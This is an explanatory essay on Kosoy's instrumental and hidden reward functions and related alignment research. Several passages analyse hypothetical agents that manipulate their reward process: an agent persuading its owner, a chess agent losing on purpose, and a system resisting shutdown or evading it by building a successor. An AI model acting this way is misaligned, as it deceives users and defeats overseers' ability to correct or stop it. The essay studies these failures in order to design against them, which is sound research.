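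Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process may still allow manipulation. If all four combinations of the parents' answers are equally likely, the child has an even chance of each goal whichever parent it asks, so it can't rig the result. But when the parents disagree, the answer it gets depends on which parent it asks, and no fact about the world settles which goal is right.

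Armstrong and colleagues give a chess example in which an agent manipulates an unriggable process. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and it is supposed to earn a reward of 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to swap the reward functions, so that it earns 1 if the other side wins. With or without the swap, it has an even chance of being rewarded for a white win, so the process is unriggable. The agent still chooses to swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Armstrong and colleagues also prove that if the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process is equivalent, in expectation, to an uninfluenceable one.

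Kosoy's sorting robot learns its rewards in an uninfluenceable way, since a weighing gives it evidence about which metal is heavier but can't change the answer. But uninfluenceable learning doesn't prevent an agent from gaining reward through persuasion. If the reward function is the probability that the owner would say yes, persuading the owner doesn't change the function, but it moves the world to a state that has a high value under that function.

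To remove the incentive, the designer has to make the owner's answer count as evidence about something the agent can't change. Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to do this. One is direct learning, in which the agent assumes that the user intends some fixed reward function and treats what the user says as evidence about it. Under certain assumptions, the agent's only reason to influence the user is then to get more informative answers. This could still go wrong, for instance if the agent forcibly interrogates the user. The designer also has to specify how the user's statements relate to the user's goals, including what a manipulated user would say. The agent can't learn this relation from data, because it never observes the intended reward function.

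The other method uses the reward function that the user would have chosen if the agent had followed some fixed, harmless policy. The agent may be able to predict this from what it has learned about how the user gives feedback. Armstrong and colleagues also propose such a counterfactual method, which can make any learning process uninfluenceable. However, the agent may ignore a genuine correction if the user would not have made it under the harmless policy.

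Neither method generally produces an instrumental reward. Suppose the owner would have said no, but the agent has persuaded them so thoroughly that they now behave exactly like someone who had always approved. No experiment that starts now can recover the original answer, so an instrumental reward can't depend on it. A semi-instrumental reward can use an answer that the agent recorded earlier, but only if the agent asked before it began persuading. Using the earlier answer also requires a rule for when the owner changes their mind for good reasons.

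### Kosoy's responses

Kosoy (2017), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, had already considered states in which the evidence about the reward is unreliable. In this setting, the agent can hand over any decision to an advisor, and it sees its reward directly. In a "corrupt" state, neither the advisor nor the reward signal is reliable. The world starts in an uncorrupt state, and the advisor must satisfy four conditions as long as it remains in one:

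- The advisor never takes an action that could lead to a corrupt state.
- The advisor never takes an action that permanently lowers the average reward that the agent can achieve in the long run.
- The advisor takes a nearly optimal action with more than some fixed minimum probability.
- There is always an action, even closer to optimal, that is certain not to lead to a corrupt state.

Hypotheses may differ on which states are corrupt, but any two must assign the same reward after a history that is uncorrupt under both. Kosoy proves that an agent with finitely many hypotheses can then keep its regret per unit of time to at most a constant times $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$. The agent has to plan 16 times as far ahead to halve this bound.

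The proof replaces all the corrupt states with a single dead end in which the reward is always 0. An agent that does well in this altered world does at least as well in the real one, because real rewards are never negative. The fourth condition ensures that the best achievable result is almost the same in both worlds, so the agent loses almost nothing by avoiding corruption.

In the box example, the agent would treat taping up a photograph as worthless if its hypothesis classed the result as corrupt. The designer wouldn't have to list every way of faking a clip, because the agent learns from the advisor's behaviour which actions are safe. But the advisor has to know how to avoid every corrupt state, which Kosoy calls unrealistic for humans. This requirement also makes the model unsuitable for the use Kosoy cares about most, helping to prevent catastrophes that humans can't prevent alone.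 The result also doesn't cover instrumental rewards, because the agent sees its reward directly. An earlier version, in which only the advisor saw the reward, required an advisor who was more likely to choose the best action than any other.

Kosoy later sketched a more elaborate design called Dialogic Reinforcement Learning. The agent asks its user questions in a formal language and attaches an explanation in ordinary language to each one. The questions concern a model of the world that includes the user's values and also "corruption", meaning anything that manipulates the user or makes the user's answers unreliable. Kosoy lists several ways in which the model could represent values:

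- perceptible rewards
- instrumental rewards
- semi-instrumental rewards
- dynamically inconsistent rewards, which change over time
- rewards with Knightian uncertainty, for which the agent has no exact probabilities

Instrumental rewards are one way to describe what the user wants, and the protection against manipulation comes from other parts of the design. The main one is quantilization, in which the agent picks at random from a top fraction of its options instead of taking the best one. Kosoy assumes that finding a useful question requires much less optimisation than finding one that manipulates the user. If so, the fraction can be set so that the agent finds many useful questions and hardly ever a harmful one. To guard against misleading explanations, the agent would also have to produce arguments against its own explanations. In its other actions, it would start from a policy known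 to be safe, such as doing nothing, and depart from it only as it learned more.

In a follow-up, Kosoy considers users who change their minds. In the model, the user has a separate reward function at each point in time and may be unsure even about the current one. Learning more about what they already value is a legitimate change, and the agent has a reason to help with it. The agent also has a reason to prevent changes to the reward function itself. This would rule out the persuasive campaign if the campaign altered what the owner valued, but the agent would have to tell the two kinds of change apart, and they can look alike from the outside. Kosoy describes the design as preliminary and gives no proof that it is safe.

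In 2023, Kosoy proposed to infer the user's values only from the time before the AI system had any influence on the user. The system would look for agents among the computations that, according to its hypotheses, the universe is running. It would recognise its user by the close two-way influence between them when it is first switched on, and then work out what the user was trying to achieve up to that point. The system would gain nothing by persuading the user afterwards, because the inferred values wouldn't change.

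This resembles Everitt and colleagues' direct learning, because the answer is a fact about the world that the system can discover but not alter. One objection is that people learn about their own values over time, partly from living with such a system. Kosoy's partial answer is that the framework treats an agent as a program, so the system would know how the past user would have responded to situations that never arose, possibly including new arguments. The proposal is still informal and depends on a method for inferring goals from behaviour that Kosoy expects to be exact only for perfect agents.

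## A bodyguard robot that is destroyed: outcomes the agent will never observe

An instrumental reward function can depend only on things that make a difference to what the agent could still observe. A destroyed agent observes nothing more, but its designer may care a great deal about what happens next. Kosoy describes a bodyguard robot whose main purpose is to keep a certain person alive. Assassins open fire, and the robot can stop the bullets only with its own body. Blocking them would destroy the robot, but it can be the best action because it may give the person time to escape or someone else time to stop the assassins.

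### One reward for every death

Kosoy's definitions assume that actions and observations continue forever. A simple way to include death is to reserve a special observation that the agent receives in every round after it dies and never before. Every course of action after death has the same result with certainty. The instrumental state is therefore the same whether the person has escaped or bled to death, so the reward is the same constant $c$ in every round after the agent's death.

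Suppose the robot earns 1 per round while the person is alive and 0 per round once the person is dead (own example). The robot can estimate this reward by checking on the person for as long as it exists. Let $\gamma=0.99$, and count from the round after the attack, so that a reward of 1 in every round is worth a total of 100. If the person will certainly die unless the robot steps in, staying back is worth 0 and stepping in is worth $100c$. The robot therefore steps in exactly when $c>0$, regardless of how likely this is to save the person. With $c=0.5$, it expects a total reward of 50 from stepping in, even if it knows that the bullets will pass through it and kill the person.

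If the person has a chance $u$ of surviving without help, staying back is worth $100u$, so the robot steps in when $c>u$. The chance of survival with the robot's help doesn't appear in this rule at all. With $c=0.5$, the robot often does the wrong thing:

| Person survives if the robot stays back | Person survives if it steps in | What the designer wants | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | Step in | Steps in |
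| 0% | 0% | Stay back | Steps in |
| 40% | 20% | Stay back | Steps in |
| 60% | 100% | Step in | Stays back |

No value of $c$ is right for both of the first two rows. A positive $c$ also gives the robot an incentive to destroy itself once the person has died of old age, since doing so raises its reward from 0 to $c$.

A semi-instrumental reward could let $c$ depend on the robot's history. For example, $c$ could be 0.9 if the robot saw pistols before it stepped in, and 0 if it saw rifles. But then the designer has to supply these numbers, or a formula for calculating them from the history. This amounts to replacing a hidden reward with its expected value, which, as before, can make a learner's regret look smaller than it is.

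### A ghost that keeps watching

Kosoy considers letting the agent become a "ghost" when it dies. It keeps observing the real world, but its actions no longer have any effect. The agent then receives different observations depending on whether the person survives or dies, so the two outcomes can have different rewards.

The ghost may exist only in the agent's expectations, so nobody has to build it. Kosoy imagines an AI system connected to a camera that monitors a room. A prior that favours simple hypotheses might lead the system to expect the video to continue after its shutdown, because "the camera shows the room" is a simpler rule than "the camera shows the room until the system shuts down, and then it shows nothing". If the extra clause takes 20 bits to write down, the simpler rule starts out about a million times as likely (own example). Both rules predict the same video until the shutdown,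 so nothing the system sees on its own camera before then can change these odds.

Kosoy calls this construct very fragile and doubts that it would guarantee reasonable behaviour. The bodyguard example shows some ways it could fail. The robot's camera is in its head, and it isn't clear what a destroyed head should continue to see. The ghost also can't turn to follow the person. If the person runs out of view, the ghost sees an empty street, much as it would if somebody had carried away the person's body. And a robot that has watched other robots' cameras go dark has evidence for a general rule that broken cameras go dark, so learning more could make it stop believing in its ghost.

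### Giving up the guarantee

Theorem 2 assumes that there are no traps, and death is usually a trap. Kosoy therefore considers replacing the regret bound with Bayes-optimality, which only requires the agent to do as well as possible on average over its prior. Unobservable rewards are ruled out because no agent can learn to pursue them, but Bayes-optimality does not guarantee learning, so the theory can allow them again. The designer can then include many dead states that all produce the same special observation but have different rewards.

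For the bodyguard, two are enough: one in which the person lives, worth 1 per round, and one in which the person dies, worth 0. The robot now steps in exactly when it believes this improves the person's chances of survival, which is correct in every row of the table.

However, the robot's beliefs may be wrong. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that its armour stops all bullets and a 40% chance that it stops none, and the person has a 50% chance of surviving if the robot stays back (own example). The robot steps in and earns 0.6 per round on average. An agent that knew whether the armour worked would step in only if it did, and would earn $0.6\cdot1+0.4\cdot0.5=0.8$ on average. The robot's regret is therefore 0.2 per round, no matter how far ahead it plans. It might do better by firing at a spare armour plate first, but only if its prior treats the result as evidence about the armour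 on its body.

Kosoy considers Bayes-optimality too weak, because it guarantees nothing about any specific environment, and too strong, because finding a Bayes-optimal policy is computationally intractable. Kosoy hoped to save the approach by using somewhat weaker forms of both the requirement and learnability, and left the details for another essay.

### An advisor for irreversible decisions

The third repair is delegative reinforcement learning, in which the agent can hand decisions to an advisor who already knows about the dangers. Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) observes that most methods with theoretical guarantees assume either that no mistake is fatal or that many fatal mistakes during training are acceptable. It proves a regret bound without either assumption for a finite set of possible finite-state MDPs.

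Suppose the bodyguard lets the advisor decide what it does during an attack, and the advisor knows whether the armour works (own example). If the armour works, the person could die if the robot stays back. If it doesn't, stepping in would destroy the robot for nothing and remove any chance the person had of surviving. Both mistakes are irreversible, so an advisor who never makes such mistakes sends the robot in if the armour works and holds it back otherwise. A single delegated decision therefore reveals whether the armour works. If the advisor holds the robot back, it can use this knowledge in later attacks. If the advisor sends it in, the robot has no later decisions to make, but it has saved the person.

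The agent avoids only the traps that its advisor knows about. In Kosoy's description, it converges to the policy that is best according to the advisor's beliefs, which the advisor couldn't have worked out alone. Kosoy proposes to combine this with instrumental rewards by dividing the states of each hypothesis into living and dead ones, under four assumptions:

- The agent's actions have no effect on what happens among the dead states.
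- Death is irreversible.
- The rewards of dead states can be anything.
- The rewards of living states depend only on the instrumental state, and the agent knows a safe way to estimate them, or can learn one.

The last assumption matters because a reward experiment could destroy the agent, for example if a bodyguard robot tested its armour by standing in front of a gun. Kosoy thought it "seems plausible" that one could prove learnability and a reasonable regret bound under these or similar assumptions, and left the proof to future work.

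No such proof seems to have appeared, but there are results on parts of the problem. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier essay by Kosoy, covers agents that know neither the environment nor the reward but have an advisor who knows both. It proves a performance guarantee for general environments, but requires the strong assumption about the advisor's choices mentioned in the previous section.

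*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) shows that, in MDPs where the agent may be unable to undo a move, it can have vanishing regret per step while asking a mentor for help in a vanishing fraction of steps. The paper measures regret by running the agent and the mentor separately from the same starting point and comparing their expected rewards. If the mentor goes to "Heaven" and the agent to "Hell", the agent's regret over $T$ steps is $T-1$. The mentor need not be optimal, so a bodyguard that wrongly stays back has no regret if its mentor would have done the same. This result addresses irreversible mistakes, but the bodyguard also needs a way to learn the value of outcomes it will never see.

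### Shutdown and self-sacrifice

Shutting down an AI system is also a kind of death. With a fixed reward $c$ for all dead states, a system would resist shutdown when it expected more than $c$ reward per round and seek it when it expected less, whatever its operators wanted. Kosoy argues that a delegative agent would behave better. If the advisor responds to a delegated decision by shutting the agent down, and one of the reward functions the agent considers possible favors shutdown, the agent will assist with it. This is relevant to corrigibility, which means that an AI system lets people correct it or switch it off.

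A system might also evade shutdown by first creating a second system to carry on its work. Kosoy answers that creating such a system may also be irreversible, so the advisor would have to approve it.

This argument requires the agent to still be unsure enough to delegate. If an agent becomes nearly certain that its operators want it to keep running, and they later change their minds, the argument doesn't ensure that it will ask again (own example). The agent must also have considered a reward function that favours shutdown, or it will have to explain the advisor's decision in some other way.

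Kosoy also speculates that delegation could explain why people sacrifice themselves. A person can't learn from experience how good the world is after their death, but the people around them can act as advisors and teach them to value what happens then. This would explain why someone might die for their family, but not why humanity might sacrifice itself, since nobody would be left to give the advice. Kosoy finds this limit compatible with intuition, but someone would disagree if they thought humanity should accept extinction to save a much larger alien civilisation with which it could never communicate.

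### A ship beyond the horizon

Some people care about things that nobody they could ever meet will observe. In *Belief in the Implied Invisible* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines sending a spaceship at nearly the speed of light towards a faraway supercluster of galaxies. By the time its passengers have founded a colony, the expansion of the universe will prevent any message from them reaching Earth. People on Earth might still think the launch worth a great effort, for the sake of those who will live in the colony.

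Bamonti (2024) notes in *Out of Sight, Not Out of Mind* that, according to the best current model of cosmology, all systems not bound together by gravity will eventually cross a cosmic event horizon, beyond which no new data can reach an observer.

Once the ship has crossed the horizon, people on Earth will observe the same things whether the colony thrives or dies, whatever they do. The two outcomes therefore belong to the same instrumental state, and an instrumental reward function must give them the same reward. A semi-instrumental reward could depend on the ship's last message, but the message is only evidence about the colony, and the designer would have to decide in advance what reward to give each possible message.

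Kosoy's argument about unobservable rewards suggests a reply, that valuing the colony is like valuing an undetectable Flying Spaghetti Monster. The comparison is fair in one respect, since no experiment on Earth can check on either of them. But the cases differ in who else could check:

| What someone values | Could they check? | Could anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| The people Alice's donation helps | Yes | Yes |
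| The person saved by a destroyed bodyguard | No | Yes, including the person |
| A colony beyond the horizon | No | The colonists |
| An undetectable deity's well-being | No | No |

A hidden atrocity is the same kind of case as Alice's donation. *The Pointers Problem* describes someone who looks at pictures of two worlds and doesn't notice the genocide in one of them, though they would prefer the world without it. An investigation could reveal the genocide, so an instrumental reward can count it. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay proposes a harder case, a sealed box that tortures a person for 50 years and then destroys all the evidence. If nobody can look inside, an instrumental reward can't count the torture. A semi-instrumental reward can still penalise an agent that remembers putting the person in the box, but it gives the agent no reason to care about a box it doesn't know about.

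The two cases also differ in their evidence. Yudkowsky separates the "implied invisible" from the "additional invisible". People believe that the ship continues to exist because this follows from simple physical laws that they believe and have tested extensively. They would need an extra law to believe that it vanishes at the horizon. The spaghetti monster is an extra assumption that no such laws imply.

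This difference affects how much a learner can lose. Suppose the extra law takes 20 bits to state, so the agent gives it a probability of about one in a million, and a thriving colony is worth 1 per round (own example). If the agent trusts the simpler laws and launches the ship, the possibility that the ship vanishes adds at most about one in a million per round to its regret. More observations won't reduce this figure, but it is already negligible. Now compare two hypotheses, one with an undetectable deity that is happy when people launch ships and one with a deity that suffers. Neither is simpler, so the agent faces the same even odds as the one that had to choose between $a_+$ and $a_-$.

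An agent can learn a great deal about the laws that determine an unobservable reward if those laws also have consequences nearby. For example, it can test the ship's engines and study how colonies fare on closer planets. It still can't have a guarantee that covers every hypothesis consistent with its observations, including those in which the laws change at the horizon. Kosoy's restriction makes such a guarantee possible, but it excludes the colony example as well as the deity example.

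Kosoy has a philosophical reason for accepting this. In a comment on *A simple sketch of how realism became unpopular* (2019), Kosoy defends instrumentalism, the view that models are tools for predicting what one will perceive. Kosoy argues that whether an AI system's model should also describe things that exist independently of it depends on its reward function. An agent with a perceptible reward needs only correct predictions, but if the reward is instrumental or semi-instrumental, the agent's model is also about the external things that matter to it. Kosoy concludes that for humans, it makes sense to talk about their perceptions and the external objects they care about, such as other people, while quarks exist only as parts of a useful model.

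But this doesn't resolve the ship example, because the people who launch the ship care about the colonists. If caring about something is enough to include it in the model, the colonists should be included. To exclude them, Kosoy needs the separate argument from learnability. That argument gives a reason to want a different reward function for a learning agent, but it doesn't imply that the colonists don't matter.

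### Learning without feedback

In a discussion of this issue with Kosoy in September 2019, Abram Demski, another AI alignment researcher, suggested that learning theory would be in serious trouble if an agent received no feedback about its reward, since it could then judge hypotheses only by their predictions. Kosoy replied that instrumental reward functions were designed for nearly this situation. An agent with such a reward function can get feedback, but not all the time, and it has to give something up to get it. The only alternative seemed to be goals like the spaghetti monster, and Kosoy wasn't sure that these were interesting to study.

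Demski replied that classic decision theory, such as Leonard Savage's, makes no assumption about whether an agent can observe what it values, and that we can still study a notion of rationality in such cases. He agreed that "learning theory" had been too broad a term and that the problem applied to reinforcement learning.

Kosoy then offered a way to include these cases by changing the standard of comparison. In "subjective learnability", Kosoy's term, the reference agent has all of the user's knowledge instead of knowing the true environment. An assistant could then learn an unobservable reward function by communicating with the user. Suppose the user thinks that one ship design has a 90% chance of founding a colony and another has a 70% chance (own example). An assistant that learns this and recommends the first design has no regret, even if the second would have done better. This standard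 is lower, like the one that results from replacing a hidden reward with its expected value, but here the assistant still has to learn what the user knows and can fail to do so.

### Values for events

Demski later developed an alternative in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020). Its target is "reductive utility", the view that a rational agent has a computable function that assigns a number to every complete physical configuration of the universe. Demski prefers a framework due to Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, in which the agent assigns probabilities and values directly to events, such as "the colony thrives". There need not be any complete descriptions of the world underneath. The values only have to fit together. If $A$ and $B$ can't both happen, then

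$$V(A\text{ or }B)=\frac{P(A)V(A)+P(B)V(B)}{P(A)+P(B)}.$$

If "the ship founds a thriving colony" is worth 100, "the ship fails" is worth 0, and the first has a probability of 0.3 given a launch, then launching is worth 30 (own example). The agent can assign this value even if no experiment could reveal the outcome. The rule resembles Kosoy's affine condition, since both require the value of an uncertain prospect to be an average. However, Kosoy averages over patterns of response that the agent could test, while Demski's events need not be testable.

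Demski's approach also allows goals that depend on the infinite future. In his example, an agent gets 10 for pushing a button on any day and −10 if it never does. This reward is discontinuous in the same way as the reward for a light that will turn red one day, so it can't be an instrumental reward. The agent can still value its prospects by tracking the probability that it will ever push the button. If this probability is 1/2 at first and falls to 1/9 after three days without a push, the value of its prospects falls from 0 to about −7.8 (own example). The agent pushes the button immediately because doing so is worth 10.

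In a review of the essay, Kosoy agreed that tying values to one theory of physics is a problem, but found the case for this solution weak. A complete solution would have to specify the language in which the agent states events and the way its values change as it observes more, and then prove something useful about the resulting agent. Kosoy also doubted that agents need uncomputable utility functions, and gave an example in which Demski's method fails. Suppose somebody picks a computer program at random, and the button gets pushed on day $n$ exactly if the program halts after $n$ steps. It is easy to simulate any number of days, but the probability that the button ever gets pushed is Chaitin's constant, which no program can compute. The agent therefore can't work out the value of its prospects.

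Demski's framework can therefore represent an agent that cares about the colony or the person the bodyguard saves, without specifying who will be able to observe them. It doesn't provide a regret bound or an algorithm for learning such values, which were Kosoy's reasons for restricting rewards.

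## From a list of world states to a reward function: hidden rewards

A designer who wants paperclips thinks of states such as "there is a clip in the box". An instrumental reward function has to give a value to every possible pattern of responses, and few people think in those terms. Theorem 1 offers one way to specify such a function, since an experiment and a scoring rule define it completely. This works well for "open the shutter and look for a clip", but less well for a goal like "the people in this city are doing well", which no single test captures. In 2023, Kosoy named the lack of a simple, natural way to specify instrumental rewards as their drawback compared with rewards on hidden states.

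Kosoy had already suggested in 2019 that a designer could start with a reward on the states of one ontology and extend it to all instrumental states.

### Filling in the missing values

Suppose the designer has a POMDP with transition rule $T$ and has given each hidden state $s$ a value $v(s)$. Each hidden state produces an instrumental state $I_T(s)$, so the task is to find an instrumental reward function $R$ with $R(I_T(s))=v(s)$ for every $s$. For a finite list of states, such a function exists exactly when the values respect every affine relation among the instrumental states. In symbols, for any weights $c_s$,

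$$\text{if }\sum_s c_s=0\text{ and }\sum_s c_s I_T(s)=0,\text{ then }\sum_s c_s v(s)=0 .$$

For the four corners of the two-test box, this is the corner equation.

Suppose the designer lists only three kinds of box (own example). A real, loose clip at $(1,1)$ is worth 1, and a photograph at $(1,0)$ and an empty box at $(0,0)$ are worth 0. Three corners of a square are affinely independent, so the designer can choose these values freely, but they determine the value of every other box. If $R=a+bp+cq$, the empty box gives $a=0$, the photograph gives $b=0$ and the clip gives $c=1$, so $R=q$. A loose bolt at $(0,1)$, which the designer never thought of, is therefore worth 1. If bolts are easier to get than clips, the agent will fill the box with bolts.

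If the designer notices this and adds the bolt to the list with a value of 0, no extension exists. The affine function with the smallest maximum error is off by 1/4 on all four values, giving 3/4 for a clip, 1/4 for either fake and −1/4 for an empty box.

The usual difficulty in larger spaces is that there are too many extensions. With two actions and two observations, specifying a two-step state takes 10 numbers, so an affine function of it has 11 coefficients. A list of three states fixes at most three of them.

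Kosoy's first idea is to choose the extension whose linear part has the smallest norm, which is roughly the one whose reward varies least. Suppose the designer has listed only the clip, worth 1, and the empty box, worth 0 (own example). The extensions are then $R=bp+(1-b)q$ for any number $b$. The natural norm here comes from the distance $d_{\mathrm{tv}}$ used in Proposition 5 and equals the gap between the highest and lowest reward on the square, $|b|+|1-b|$. This is 1 for every $b$ from 0 to 1, so all of these extensions tie, including $p$, which makes a photograph as good as a clip, and $q$, which makes a bolt as good as a clip.

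The ordinary Euclidean norm would break the tie at $b=\tfrac12$, but the box gives no reason to prefer that norm. Kosoy points out that, unlike the Euclidean norm, the natural norms on instrumental states don't come from an inner product, so the choice is usually not unique. One could instead project every state onto the listed ones and use the value there. This has the same problem, since $(p,q)$ could be projected onto the line between the empty box and the clip at $(p,p)$, at $(q,q)$ or somewhere in between.

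The second idea is Occam's razor. If the experiment and scoring rule from Theorem 1 are computable, the designer could choose the extension for which the shortest program computes them both. But "open the shutter and score 1 for a clip" is about as short as "shake the box and score 1 for a rattle", so the programming language might determine whether the agent makes photographs or bolts. Choosing the shortest program also favours simple tests, which may be the easiest to fake.

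Kosoy also mentions averaging over random extensions, with more weight on the simpler ones. An average of extensions is also an extension. For example, if $p$ and $q$ each have weight 45% and $2q-p$ has 10%, the average is $0.35p+0.65q$ (own example). Averaging avoids having to pick a single candidate, but the weights still depend on the language. Kosoy left all of these ideas to future research.

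De Blanc's translation between ontologies may not avoid the choice. It matches each new state with a mixture of old ones, but Kosoy doesn't know whether this produces an instrumental reward and sees no reason why it should. A simplified version of the method (own example) matches the bolt with whichever mixture of the three listed boxes best predicts both tests. That mixture is half clip and half empty box, so the bolt is worth 1/2. This seems a better value than 1, but it breaks the corner equation. A box equally likely to contain a photograph or a bolt would be worth 1/4, and a box equally likely to contain a clip or nothing would be worth 1/2, although no experiment could tell the two apart.

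An affine translation would avoid the inconsistency, but the only affine way to describe a bolt in terms of the listed boxes is "one clip plus one empty box minus one photograph", which isn't a probability mixture. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior* (2025) imposes a similar requirement on a different problem, in which a system infers what people value from their feedback and needs a model of what they believe. That model can be inexact and still be good enough if a linear map translates its features into the person's features in a way that fits those beliefs.

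All of these methods also require the designer to locate the listed states among the instrumental states. Calculating $I_T(s)$ requires the whole transition rule, including how every lever works. If a lever clicks 30% of the time in the designer's model and 40% of the time in reality, the real box may not match any mixture of the listed states. The box's value then depends on the method of extension, even if the designer's list gives the exact value of a clip.

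### Leaving some probabilities open

In 2023, Kosoy proposed a kind of ontology that requires the designer to know less. It has a set $S$ of states, each of which determines what the agent observes. For each state and action, the ontology gives a closed, convex set of allowed probability distributions over the next state instead of a single distribution. Convexity means that the set includes every mixture of its members. The ontology can also give a set of this kind for the starting distribution.

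Such sets come from infra-Bayesianism. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), the interviewer, Daniel Filan, illustrates their use with an agent that predicts a sequence of bits. Suppose the agent treats every odd-numbered bit as an independent fair coin toss, but only a third of these bits are ones in the long run. The agent's prior gives probability zero to that long-run frequency. If the agent instead allows a set of distributions for the odd-numbered bits, the set can include the true one.

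An ontology for the shuttered box could have four states, with the shutter closed or open and a clip present or absent (own example). It fixes what the agent sees in each state, such as a dark box when the shutter is closed, and that opening the shutter reveals whatever was inside at that moment. Nothing else is fixed, so pulling a lever or closing the shutter again may lead to a clip with any probability.

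Filling in the gaps gives a definite world, which Kosoy calls a hidden environment. It is an ordinary POMDP, possibly with much more detailed states, plus a translation map that assigns each detailed state to a state of the ontology. The observations must match, and the translated probabilities must stay within the allowed sets. In one hidden environment for the box, the detailed states might describe the position of every wire and mouse, and the left lever might produce a clip with probability 0.8. The map determines which arrangements of wire count as a clip.

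A hidden reward function assigns a number to each state of the ontology, or to each pair of a state and an action. In the example, the designer gives a reward of 1 to the two states with a clip and 0 to the others. The designer doesn't have to know how the levers work. The agent can replace one theory of wires with another, as long as each theory comes with a translation map.

However, the map is part of the agent's hypothesis, and observations may not determine it. Suppose the designer adds a state in which the box contains a photograph that looks exactly like a clip. Two hidden environments can then produce the same observations under every policy, even though the left lever makes clips in one and photographs in the other. The example with $s_-$ and $s_+$ has the same structure, so ruling out traps is not enough to make hidden rewards learnable.

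Planning is easier in a unifilar MDP, where the current state, the action and the next observation together determine the next state. An agent that knows the environment can therefore always work out the state from its history. Kosoy calls a unifilar MDP with a translation map a relative unifilar MDP. An agent that knows which relative unifilar MDP it is in can find the best policy efficiently, because it always knows its hidden reward, but learning which one it is in may be impossible.

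### Which hidden rewards can an agent test?

Hidden rewards are easy to specify, and instrumental rewards are learnable at least in the setting of Theorem 2. Kosoy therefore asks when a hidden reward has a semi-instrumental equivalent. Given a hidden reward $r$, the question is whether there is a semi-instrumental reward $R$ such that, in every hidden environment and after every history $h$ that can occur there,

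$$R(h,\mu_h)=\mathbb{E}\left[r(s)\mid h\right],$$

where $\mu_h$ is the instrumental state after $h$ and $s$ is the current state of the ontology. The expectation uses the probabilities of that one environment, so it doesn't mix hypotheses together as the "perceived effective reward" did.

The four-state ontology passes this test. While the shutter is closed, the probability that the box contains a clip equals the probability that opening the shutter would show one, in every hidden environment, so $R$ is that probability. While the shutter is open, the latest observation shows whether the box contains a clip, so $R$ is 1 or 0. This reward has to be semi-instrumental because, once the shutter is open, the contents are about to change, and the world's future responses may be the same whether or not the agent has just seen a clip.

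The test fails for a photograph that looks like a clip. After the same history and with the same future responses, one hidden environment gives an expected reward of 1 and another gives 0, so no single value of $R$ fits both.

A hidden reward can also fail when every pair of states is distinguishable. Suppose the ontology contains all four kinds of box from the two-test example, and a real clip is worth 1 while the others are worth 0 (own example). The agent could tell any two kinds apart by choosing the right test. But, as with the two shipments of boxes, it cannot distinguish a hidden environment with an even mix of clips and empty boxes from one with an even mix of photographs and bolts. The expected hidden reward is 1/2 in the first environment and 0 in the second.

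Removing the bolt from the ontology solves the problem. The three remaining corners form a triangle, and each point in a triangle can be written as a mixture of its corners in only one way. Every hidden reward on these three states therefore has an equivalent. If a clip is worth 1 and the other two states are worth 0, the equivalent is again $q$.

Kosoy asks for a general description of the hidden rewards that have an equivalent, and of the ontologies in which every hidden reward has one. An answer would let a designer write a reward in familiar terms and check whether an agent could test it. If the agent could, Theorem 1 would give an experiment for each history. A learning guarantee would still require extending the regret bound to all semi-instrumental rewards. No answer to Kosoy's question seems to have appeared since 2023.

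The designer might not know the right ontology either. *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, a running collection of research notes, suggests that a user's preferences may refer to an ontology that neither the AI system nor the user can observe. The system would then need to be uncertain about ontologies. This raises a technical problem, because two ontologies that differ only in the names of their states should count as the same. Kosoy sketches a way to define probabilities over ontologies using category theory, but has not checked all the details.

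### Ontologies that rule nothing out

The ontology without bolts made every reward testable by excluding a kind of box that could exist. If the agent encounters boxes that always rattle and never show a clip, no hidden environment over this ontology fits what the agent sees. The agent's hidden reward is then undefined, and the equivalent, $q$, is 1.

Kosoy calls an ontology undogmatic if it admits every possible observable environment, that is, every way the world might respond to the agent. An undogmatic ontology is easy to find if it doesn't have to meet any other conditions. The difficulty is to find one with a hidden reward that an agent can learn to pursue in trap-free relative unifilar MDPs, and that isn't just a perceptible reward in disguise. The first three examples below are each missing one of these properties (own examples):

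| Ontology | What the agent values | Undogmatic? | Learnable without traps? | Imperceptible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The latest observation | Seeing a clip | Yes | Yes | No |
| The shuttered box with four states | A clip in the box | No | Yes | Yes |
| The latest observation and the mood of an undetectable deity | A happy deity | Yes | No | Yes |
| Instrumental states | A clip if the shutter opened now | Yes | Yes | Yes |

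The four-state box is dogmatic because, for instance, it has no room for a shutter that jams and leaves the box dark.

The last row gives the example Kosoy used to prove that all three properties are compatible. The ontology's states are the instrumental states, the starting state is completely open, and the hidden reward is any nontrivial instrumental reward function. But this ontology has infinitely many states, and in 2023 Kosoy didn't know whether a finite one could work.

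Kosoy later found a way to construct many examples, including finite ones. Each state fixes the current observation and predicts, for some courses of action, exactly what the agent would observe next. Any two states must contradict each other about at least one observation. After an action, the next state can be any state that agrees with the current state's remaining predictions, and there must always be at least one such state. The probabilities can otherwise be chosen freely.

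The simplest family of examples predicts the results of every possible sequence of $n$ actions. With $|A|$ actions and $|O|$ observations, there are

$$|O|^{\,1+|A|+|A|^2+\dots+|A|^n}$$

states. For two actions and two observations, this is 2 states for $n=0$, 8 for $n=1$, 128 for $n=2$ and 32,768 for $n=3$.

With $n=0$, a state is just the current observation, so every hidden reward that depends only on the state is perceptible. When $n=1$ and the two actions are opening the box and shaking it, a state consists of the current observation and the result that each action would give (own example). The possible pairs of results are the four corners of the square.

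Definite predictions are compatible with a world that involves chance. Before each action, the hidden environment can randomly determine what each test would show, and the agent then sees only the result of the test it chooses. This allows any probabilities $p$ and $q$, so the ontology is undogmatic.

The environment can also correlate the two results, and the agent can't detect this. If $p=q=\tfrac12$, the chance that both tests would succeed may be anything from $0$ to $\tfrac12$. A hidden reward for boxes that would pass both tests depends on this correlation. If two levers differ only in this correlation, the agent can never find out which one is better.

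This explains why the result can't cover every hidden reward if hidden environments can have such correlations. Kosoy apparently first wrote that learning would be possible for any continuous hidden reward, then changed this to "some non-trivial" ones. The revised claim is still a belief with no published proof. Kosoy adds that these hidden rewards are equivalent to instrumental ones if they don't depend on the action.

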